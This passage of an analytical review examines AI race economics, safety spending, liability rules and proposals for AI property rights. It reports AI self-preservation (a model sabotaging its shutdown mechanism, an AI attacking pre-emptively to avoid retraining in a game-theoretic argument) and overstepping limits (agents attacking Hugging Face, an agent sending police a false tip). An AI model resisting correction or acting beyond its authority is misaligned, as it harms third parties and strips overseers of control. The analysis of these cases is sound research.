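Developers are much more open about mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published the proof and a computer-checkable version eight days after finding it. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument.

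Nobody can own the idea in a proof. Copyright protects at most the wording, and patent law excludes mathematical truths, whoever discovers them. A developer that kept a proof secret would usually have nothing to sell, and would lose the credit if a rival's model later found a proof. Human mathematicians have the same reason to publish. Credit matters enough to cause disputes. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

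A proof also partly solves Arrow's problem of selling information that a buyer cannot inspect. Anyone can check the proof, so customers, investors and possible recruits can see how capable the model is without learning how the developer built it. The companies published the proofs without releasing the weights of the models that found them.

This openness is therefore weak evidence of how developers would treat a more profitable discovery. If a model found a way to halve the cost of training its successor, publishing the method would earn its developer some admiration but give every rival the same saving. The developer would have good reason to keep it secret.

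### Slowing down when rivals can hide their progress

Secrecy about capabilities affects whether competing developers can slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent what researchers know about controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means staying level with the threshold and taking no risk. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

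In an example with invented figures, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 2.5 percent, so pacing is better for both once the danger from racing exceeds 2.5 percent a year. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 5 percent a year of growth. When the danger is between 2.5 and 5 percent, the firms may either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 5 percent, it no longer makes sense for a firm to race forever, even if its rival does.

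In this version each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new model stays hidden until the firm deploys it, and that only deployed models affect profits and danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can now build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races after finding out. The table applies their condition to the same figures, with a constant danger whenever the firms are above the threshold.

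| Danger from racing (% a year) | Longest deployment lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 2.6 | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 11 years |
| 5 or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small secret lead is then tempting. A short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because in this version of the model both firms could still race at any lag.

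Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluator would need to report only how capable the models are, not how the firm trained them. Firms could therefore keep their most valuable trade secrets and still give rivals the information needed for pacing.

### When observation is not enough

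Fudenberg and Koh (2026) change two assumptions in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

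If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps racing. In the paper's numerical example, racing carries a 63 percent risk of disaster within one unit of time, which we can read as a year. Racing forever becomes a possible outcome if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The threshold is this long only because racing is so dangerous in the example.

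Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop, the result depends on the average delay in an unexpected way.

| Average delay before a firm notices | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | They may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 year | They always race forever |
| 6 months | They can stop, and racing forever is no longer certain |

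If each firm can see whether the other has stopped only after a three-year delay, two rational firms can agree to stop on a particular day, because waiting to check would mean years of extra danger. With a one-year delay, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to continue until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. With a six-month delay, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. A partial increase in transparency can therefore make the outcome worse. More trust almost eliminates this problem. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the delay is six months, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.7 percent.

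These results seem to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which developers take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In that model, each developer chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what others do, so a developer that learns it is barely ahead can only cut safety. When firms can respond to each other, the same information lets them reward restraint. AI developers can respond in this way, but Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. A pact among several developers in different countries would be harder to observe and trust.

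### Publishing every finding

A developer can reveal how capable its model is without revealing its methods. Gan considers what would happen if every developer also published its capability findings immediately. They would all then work from one shared frontier, so a developer that did more research would bring the finish closer for everyone but gain no advantage in the race for the prize.

Sharing also makes each developer take full account of the danger it creates. When three developers share their findings, extra research by one brings their common finish forward by only a third as much as the same extra research by all three. The time a developer saves therefore shrinks in the same proportion as the danger it counts, so it weighs the two as it would under a common rule. In Gan's baseline, developers who share their findings do as little capability research as they would under that rule.

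Gan treats this as an ideal case and notes that, in practice, findings come out late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. Even a modest delay in publication restores part of the contest. With Gan's estimate of contest sensitivity, a six-month head start raises a developer's chance of winning against two level rivals from 33 to 44 percent. Patents would share findings far too slowly, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and Gan's baseline race lasts only 18 months.

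In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a long lead has time to test its system or limit what it does. If publication lets rivals catch up, any precaution that takes time may make it lose the race. In Armstrong's formula, if losing is as bad as a disaster, cutting a leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers its safety from 30 to 10 percent. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

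Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they imagine different kinds of openness. In Gan's ideal case, developers publish so completely that nobody can win by being faster. Bostrom's concern applies when publication brings developers closer together but leaves a last private step that decides the winner. Gan's developers also start level, so they have no safety margin to lose, while Bostrom worries about a leader that could lose its margin. Gan assumes a fixed number of developers, but published methods would make it cheaper for new ones to enter. Developers now publish only part of their work, often late, which is closer to the case Bostrom feared.

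In Gan's model, the industry's total earnings also stay the same after developers give their findings away. In practice, new entrants could use those findings to compete, which would lower profits and give developers less reason to buy computing capacity. That might slow the race further, but it also explains why no developer would choose such openness alone. Without an exclusive right to its capabilities, a developer that published everything would lose its lead, while its rivals would keep any lead they had.

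## How ownership affects spending on safety

Safety work costs a developer both money and time. Ownership affects how much of each it will spend, because it changes the answers to four questions:

- How much of the harm from an accident would the developer have to pay for?
- How much more will customers pay for a safer model?
- How much future profit would a disaster destroy?
- How much does a delay reduce the developer's chance of winning the race?

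### Paying for only part of the harm

Suppose a new model could cause an accident that does $1,000 million of harm. If the developer spends *s* million dollars on safety, the probability of the accident is

0.1 × e^(−*s*/10)

With no safety work the risk is 10 percent, and each additional $10 million removes about 63 percent of whatever risk remains. A developer that has to pay a fraction *b* of the harm keeps spending until the last million saves it exactly one million in expected damages. This happens at

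*s* = 10 × ln(10*b*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Safety spending ($ million) | Remaining risk | Safety spending plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 1% | 33 |
| 30% | 11 | 3.3% | 44 |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 100 |

A developer that bears 30 percent of the harm spends about half as much on safety as one that bears all of it, and leaves more than three times as much risk. A developer that bears 10 percent spends nothing, because even the first million it spent would save it only a million in damages.

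Even if the law made the developer liable for all the harm, the result could still be the one in the second or third row. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A developer with $300 million therefore takes the same precautions as if the harm were only $300 million, and one with $100 million takes none.

Stronger ownership can therefore make liability more effective. If better rights let the poorer developer keep another $200 million of its returns, its safety spending rises from nothing to $11 million. The increase depends on the money still being in the company when the accident happens. A developer that pays it out to shareholders beforehand has no more reason to spend on safety than it had without the better rights.

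Shavell also compared two liability rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court requires. Suppose a developer has $400 million and the court requires it to spend $23 million on safety, the best level of care. Under strict liability, the developer spends $14 million and leaves a 2.5 percent risk of harm. Under negligence, falling short of the required care would lead to an expected loss of $24 million in safety costs and damages, so the developer spends the full $23 million and avoids liability.

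This comparison follows Shavell in treating care as effort that does not use up the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. Under a negligence rule, a court must also know how much care is enough, which is harder for a new kind of AI model than for a delivery van.

### Charging customers for safety

A developer that never pays damages may still invest in safety because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine, while the developer pays nothing.

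The model has four stages. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over the access fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travellers.

The developer's safety work benefits every agency. But the developer pays for it before bargaining starts, so the agencies keep part of the gain without having paid for it. Suppose the developer and each agency have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription and do some training themselves, and quadrupling the developer's safety data only doubles the data's value to an agency. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. With 80 percent of the bargaining power, it would collect about 64 percent. The agencies would gain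 by jointly paying for more data, but each bargains separately.

In this case the chatbots end up just as safe because each agency makes up the difference, but this wastes money because ten agencies pay for work the developer could have done once. Chatbots can end up less safe when the developer does all the safety training but receives only part of the benefit.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. Competition between the agencies therefore has the opposite effect from a race, generally leading them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

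Tsoy's model covers common errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, which become rarer with more training data. It excludes catastrophes, where the mechanism would probably be weaker. An agency will pay to avoid embarrassing itself in front of its customers, but it has much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

A regulator might respond by requiring deployers to meet a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make products less safe. In their model, a developer and a deployer share the revenue from a product, and a safer product earns more. The developer first pays to bring the model to some level of safety, and the deployer then pays to improve it further. For each of them, doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

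The table works through one of their examples, assuming that the two always split the revenue equally. The numbers have no natural unit.

| Rule | Safety level the developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
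| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the developer has to contribute some safety, because the deployer will add only 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the law requires the deployer to bring safety up to 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the deployer to provide all of it. Final safety then falls, even though everyone obeys the rule. A rule of 0.38 lowers it further.

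The last row shows that a stricter rule for both sides can double safety and raise both profits. Each side gains when the other does more for safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so unless a rule makes it binding. This result depends on customers paying more for safety, so it would not apply to a danger that customers don't notice or care about.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The effect of a safety rule also depends heavily on what deployers do when the developer contributes less. Tsoy's travel agencies do more safety training themselves until they reach the level they wanted anyway, so a rule requiring less than that has no effect. In the earlier model, the deployer does the same amount of safety work on a bad AI model as on a good one unless the law forces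 it to do more. Deployers can probably correct problems with tone or factual errors themselves, but they are unlikely to be able to remove a frontier model's ability to break into computers.

The models also differ on the effect of giving developers a larger share of the returns. In Tsoy's model, a larger share gives developers more reason to invest in safety. Laufer and colleagues find that it causes a wider range of rules to backfire and increases the resulting loss of safety. A government that lets developers claim more of what their customers earn would therefore have more reason to regulate the developers directly.

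### Future profits and the cost of delay

A developer can also lose its own business in a disaster, through bankruptcy, a ban or the departure of its customers. If *L* is everything it stands to lose in the $1,000 million accident, including damages and future profits, it spends

*s* = 10 × ln(*L*/100)

A developer worth $300 million spends $11 million on safety if an accident would destroy the company, even if it would never have to pay the victims. Having to pay damages adds little to this spending because the company would already lose its whole business. Damages matter more for accidents that hurt outsiders but don't affect the company's sales.

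Racing adds a further cost. If each million spent on safety also takes time that costs the developer *d* million of its expected prize, the formula becomes

*s* = 10 × ln[*L* / (100 × (1 + *d*))]

Suppose a developer would lose $300 million in a disaster. It would lose $200 million from business it keeps whoever wins the race, and $100 million from its expected share of the prize. Each $1 million it spends on safety also delays it, which reduces that expected share by another $1 million.

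| Change in what the developer owns | Amount it could lose ($ million) | Prize lost per $1 million of safety work ($ million) | Safety spending ($ million) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Business it keeps anyway doubles | 500 | 1 | 9 | 4% |
| Prize doubles | 400 | 2 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Both double | 600 | 2 | 7 | 5% |

A larger prize gives the developer more to lose in a disaster, but it also makes delay more harmful to the developer, and here the second effect is stronger. When both kinds of income double, safety spending rises only because the cost of safety work becomes small relative to the income at stake. If safety work caused delay but required no money, doubling both incomes would not change how much of it the developer did, just as a levy on all returns does not slow the race in Gan's model.

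### What racing does to careful work

The best measurements of racing and quality come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures such as how much detail the data can show. Hill and Stein used facts that researchers knew before starting to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure, and called this prediction the structure's potential.

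Structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins may simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared these scientists with federally funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive. Those groups had less reason to race because they published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for everyone else.

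After this comparison, competition still sped up high-potential work by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size moves an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative because the federal groups may have felt some competition too. In their survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer checks.

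This supports the idea that a larger prize for being first reduces care, since quality fell most in the most valuable projects. A review in Jotwell connects the study to a long-standing worry that patents encourage inventors to rush because they go to the first to file. But a poor protein structure is a mild failure, because later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If a dangerous AI model caused a disaster, releasing it again more carefully would not undo the harm. AI developers may be more careful than biologists for that reason, but if they do rush, the damage will be harder to repair.

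*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested racing more directly, with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company developing a technology against one rival. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points but risked losing everything, and that risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

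Neither of the two predictions the researchers registered in advance held. Players did not behave significantly differently when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rivals and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 percent.

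The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in the other. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves were faster.

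The experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties alone would make racing developers careful. But the players risked only their own winnings in a short game, and they had no lawyers, insurers or boards to make them think about the worst case.

### Extra safety work during a race

A government could require developers to do more safety work than they would choose to do. Gan finds that racing developers would then speed up. The table shows the results from his three-developer model when a rule fixes the share of computing that goes to safety research.

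| Computing for safety (%) | Computing for capability research in a race (%) | Probability of catastrophe in a race (%) | Probability under a common rule on speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 59 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

More safety research makes fast development less dangerous, so a month of delay prevents less harm and developers are less willing to delay. Gan measures this effect most clearly by making safety research 25 percent more productive. If developers kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

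Extra safety work still helps in these calculations, and they may exaggerate how much developers speed up. In the last row, developers put every remaining chip into research and leave none for customers. This costs them nothing because the model ignores income earned during the race, but a real developer needs that income to pay for its chips.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan thinks the accord can reduce risk by improving safety work but will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

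This is a fair reading of the accord, but the model does not measure how well audits work. An auditor who finds a serious flaw might persuade a board to delay a release, and the model leaves out such delays. The accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, and unpublished results do little to reassure a company that its rivals are holding back too.

The 5 percent that Gan's developers start with is an assumption, and none of these models uses a developer's actual spending on safety. Comparing developers' spending would require a common definition of safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but training it to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. One company might count only its safety researchers' salaries, while another includes their computing. Neither figure would include the profit a company gave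 up by delaying a release, which could be the largest cost.

### Making developers liable

In autumn 2026, strict liability attracted growing support as a way to make developers take safety more seriously. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the rule in many places that the owner of a tiger must pay if it hurts someone. Kahn links the growing support to a series of incidents, such as Anthropic's disclosure in October that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

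The argument for pairing ownership with liability is that whoever collects the returns should also pay for the harm. In the first example, a developer that is liable for all the harm spends $23 million on safety and expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it needs at least $33 million in income to offer the model. If the model is worth $60 million to a deployer, the two can agree on a fee between those amounts, and the project goes ahead at a higher price than it would without liability.

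Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that gives away its weights has no fee it could raise to cover the liability, and it cannot cut off someone who misuses them. Wealthy companies might therefore stop releasing open models while companies with few assets kept releasing them, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

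A developer that pays for accidents in its customers' products may prefer to sell those products itself, so that it controls how people use the model and keeps the profit. This would give developers another reason to compete with their customers.

Strict liability also does little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth. Insurance could help, but Shavell showed that firms unable to cover the full damage have little reason to buy it. A firm with $30,000 that insures itself against $100,000 of liability spends seven-tenths of its premium on losses it would never have paid. A government could make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and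 less careful when they cannot. An AI insurer would therefore need access to a developer's safety tests before setting a price.

Both requirements can also shut out firms that have little money but would have done more good than harm. In AI, this would protect large developers from new competitors. If fewer developers remained, the race might slow, but each developer would have more power over its customers.

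On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July. According to the complaint, about 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

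The state is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices and another against public nuisances, and it argues that OpenAI behaved badly rather than relying on strict liability. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case concerns something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

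Strict liability might have cost OpenAI little here. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets, but that the attack affected no other customer-facing models or data. Damages for such limited harm would probably be small, even though the incident suggested a much worse one was possible. California can seek penalties without proving large losses, and it is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue, which Rhodium Group estimates at $40 billion a year. A court could count violations differently, but the state would need 200,000 violations by each entity to reach $1 billion.

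The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. This would link the penalty to the company's returns, but those profits are hard to identify. A security test earns no revenue, so the state would have to show that OpenAI saved money by skipping safeguards or won customers by misleading them.

The court orders that California is requesting could have more effect than the fines, because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The orders would not bind its competitors, so any resulting delay would give those companies time to catch up or pull ahead.

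## What changes if AI systems own what they earn

Under current law, the returns from AI work can go to a developer, a deployer or a user, but never to the AI system, which is itself property. Its owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and no court would enforce a contract in its favour. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems about as capable as people own property, make contracts and sue anyone who injures them. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue from human safety and leave aside whether AI systems are conscious.

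### State laws against AI ownership

Some American states are writing the opposite rule into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. At the end of June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, was also challenging Utah's law in court.

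Ohio's H.B. 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A Missouri bill would also prohibit them from owning property, according to Fox News.

These bills would change little at first, because AI systems own nothing today. They would mainly stop courts from gradually recognizing AI ownership as cases came up. None of the laws or bills expires or requires a later review. The sponsor of the Washington bill was mainly reacting to a city that had given legal rights to a river, and the bill lists AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects.

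Oklahoma's sponsor had the more practical concern that companies might shift "accidents onto the AI". An AI system with little money couldn't pay for a serious accident, so any law that let AI systems own property would have to keep their developers and users liable as well.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that pursue some goals their developers don't want. These systems are strong enough that they might escape human control, but not strong enough to defeat humans easily. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system and replace it with a more obedient one. If the AI can foresee this, it has good reason to act first. The table gives the value of each outcome to each side.

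| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by humans includes ordinary retraining as well as deletion. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had been peaceful.

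Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it. A promise never to delete it isn't credible, since humans could gain by breaking the promise later. The two sides can't sign a peace treaty either, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts between humans and AI systems. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, and a court could enforce that deal. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

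This still doesn't guarantee peace, as they acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack should attack first. The trust required depends on how much trade is worth. If *C* is what each side expects to earn from trade and *p* is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, trading is better when

*p* × *C* > *p* × 5,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000

| Number of deals | Value of trade to each side | Chance of peace needed to make trading worthwhile |
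|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |

Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack, and it has to happen often. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal is worth over 0.06 percent less than the one before, no number of deals adds up to 5,000. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, one deal a day is worth about 11,500 in total, while one deal a week is worth only about 1,600. Their figures are illustrative, and a real AI economy could involve billions of deals, but an AI with few opportunities to trade would still have reason to attack.

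Humans also need something to sell. Even an AI that does everything better than people might hire them. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may gain more by taking their energy than by hiring them.

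Salib and Goldstein cite research on trade between people to support the idea that trade reduces conflict. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or rewrite the other's goals.

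### Unfree labour and economic growth

Salib and Goldstein also summarize their economic argument for the same rights in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They compare AI systems that own nothing with serfs, slaves and other unfree workers. Such workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else takes what they produce. They also can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful, just as OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic. And a worker who can neither sign a contract nor pay damages has less reason to keep promises or avoid harming others.

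Windfall Trust cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 percent and its total output by nearly 18 percent. It also cites Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. Windfall Trust says, without giving a source, that after collectivization about 3 percent of Soviet farmland remained in private hands and produced 40 to 60 percent of the country's food.

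The Russian case comes closest of the three to testing free labour. East and West Germany also differed in their equipment, prices and management. Soviet families may have put far more hours into each hectare of their own land, which would explain part of the difference in output per hectare.

Unfree labour was often very profitable for the people who controlled it, which helped it survive even where it made everyone else poorer. AI developers would presumably also resist losing control of their models. Windfall Trust suggests paying developers a share of what their models earn, so that they would still have a reason to build new ones.

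### Would an AI work harder for pay?

Unlike a landlord with serfs, a developer shapes what its model pursues and can train it to work hard without paying it. Windfall Trust responds that controlling AI systems is expensive and unreliable, and that current models already adjust their work to suit their own goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. This is evidence that a model can resist control, but not that it would write better code if it were paid.

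Arbel and colleagues offer a better reason to expect AI systems to respond to pay. An agent needs computing power to do anything, so it has reason to look after money that buys computing power, whatever its goal and whether or not it has feelings. This argument holds only if the agent's goal lasts. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight has no use for money after booking it. Pay would mainly motivate an AI with long-term goals of its own, which developers try to avoid building.

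Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same tasks, letting only one spend part of its earnings on a project of its choice, and comparing the quality of their work. The results would be better evidence about AI systems than figures about serfs are.

Developers already sell access to anyone who will pay, so AI labour reaches valuable uses more easily than serf labour did. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products. A model that could choose its customers might work on those products if that work paid best.

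### Rights that training could undo

If the law let a model keep 20 percent of its earnings, the developer could train the model to hand the money back. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems sue over intentional harm, but they acknowledge that their description of this right is vague, and courts would have to decide whether retraining counts as harm. The right could hardly protect a model from the training that created it, so a developer could legally build models that always give their earnings away.

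If training fully removed a model's conflicting goals, the developer would not need to bargain with it. If the model only appeared to have given up those goals, it could still be dangerous, and the developer would have removed the incentive meant to keep it peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to respect AI property because they will gain more from trade than from taking it. This may be true of humanity as a whole, but one developer decides whether to delete a model. That developer gets the full benefit of a more obedient replacement, while most of the danger of retaliation falls on other people. This is a form of the hazard externality, so courts would have to enforce the rights against individual developers.

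They favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them. Humans would be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would show their intentions more convincingly than a promise. If humans waited until an AI was dangerous, the same offer would look like a tactic.

### If AI systems became rich

AI systems can work around the clock and copy themselves, so they might eventually own most of the world's wealth. Windfall Trust replies that governments could tax and redistribute it, as they do with human wealth, and that faster growth would make up for what AI systems consume. If AI systems consumed half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If AI ownership raised annual growth from 3 to 5 percent, reaching that point would take 36 years. If the AI systems' share kept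 rising, humans would wait longer and might never be better off.

Taxing AI systems also requires humans to stay in control of government. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI, but they suggest banning AI systems from investing in political influence or weapons, and from improving themselves without human oversight. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce or broad privacy rights. Such rules are easier to enforce if AI systems own property, because it can be taken away as a penalty.

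Growing AI wealth could hurt humans even if peace lasted. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI side became strong enough to win nine times out of ten, it would expect 72 percent from fighting, and humans would expect 8 percent. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humans could get at most 28 percent without a war.

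### What AI ownership would do to the race

Gan's race model doesn't include payments to AI systems, so what follows is an inference from it. If every AI system kept the same share of its earnings, the effect would resemble that of the levy on all returns. Developers would probably invest less in computing power, but being first would matter as much as before.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) opposes such a division for this reason. He argues that a company will invest fully in an AI only if it owns everything the AI produces, and that the social benefit of full investment is greater than any gain from dividing the returns.

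The economic argument for AI rights suggests that developers might be able to share returns with AI systems without earning less. If ownership made AI systems 18 percent more productive, matching the rise in Russia's total output, a developer could give up about 15 percent of the returns and earn as much as before. A developer that believed this could offer its model the same deal today. The model couldn't rely on the offer, because the developer could lawfully take the money back, but it could if it had a legal right to the money.

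The reward for being first would shrink if AI systems could also choose whom to work for. A model that left for a rival would take its abilities with it and shorten the winner's lead. Developers would then have less reason to race, but also less reason to train such a model.

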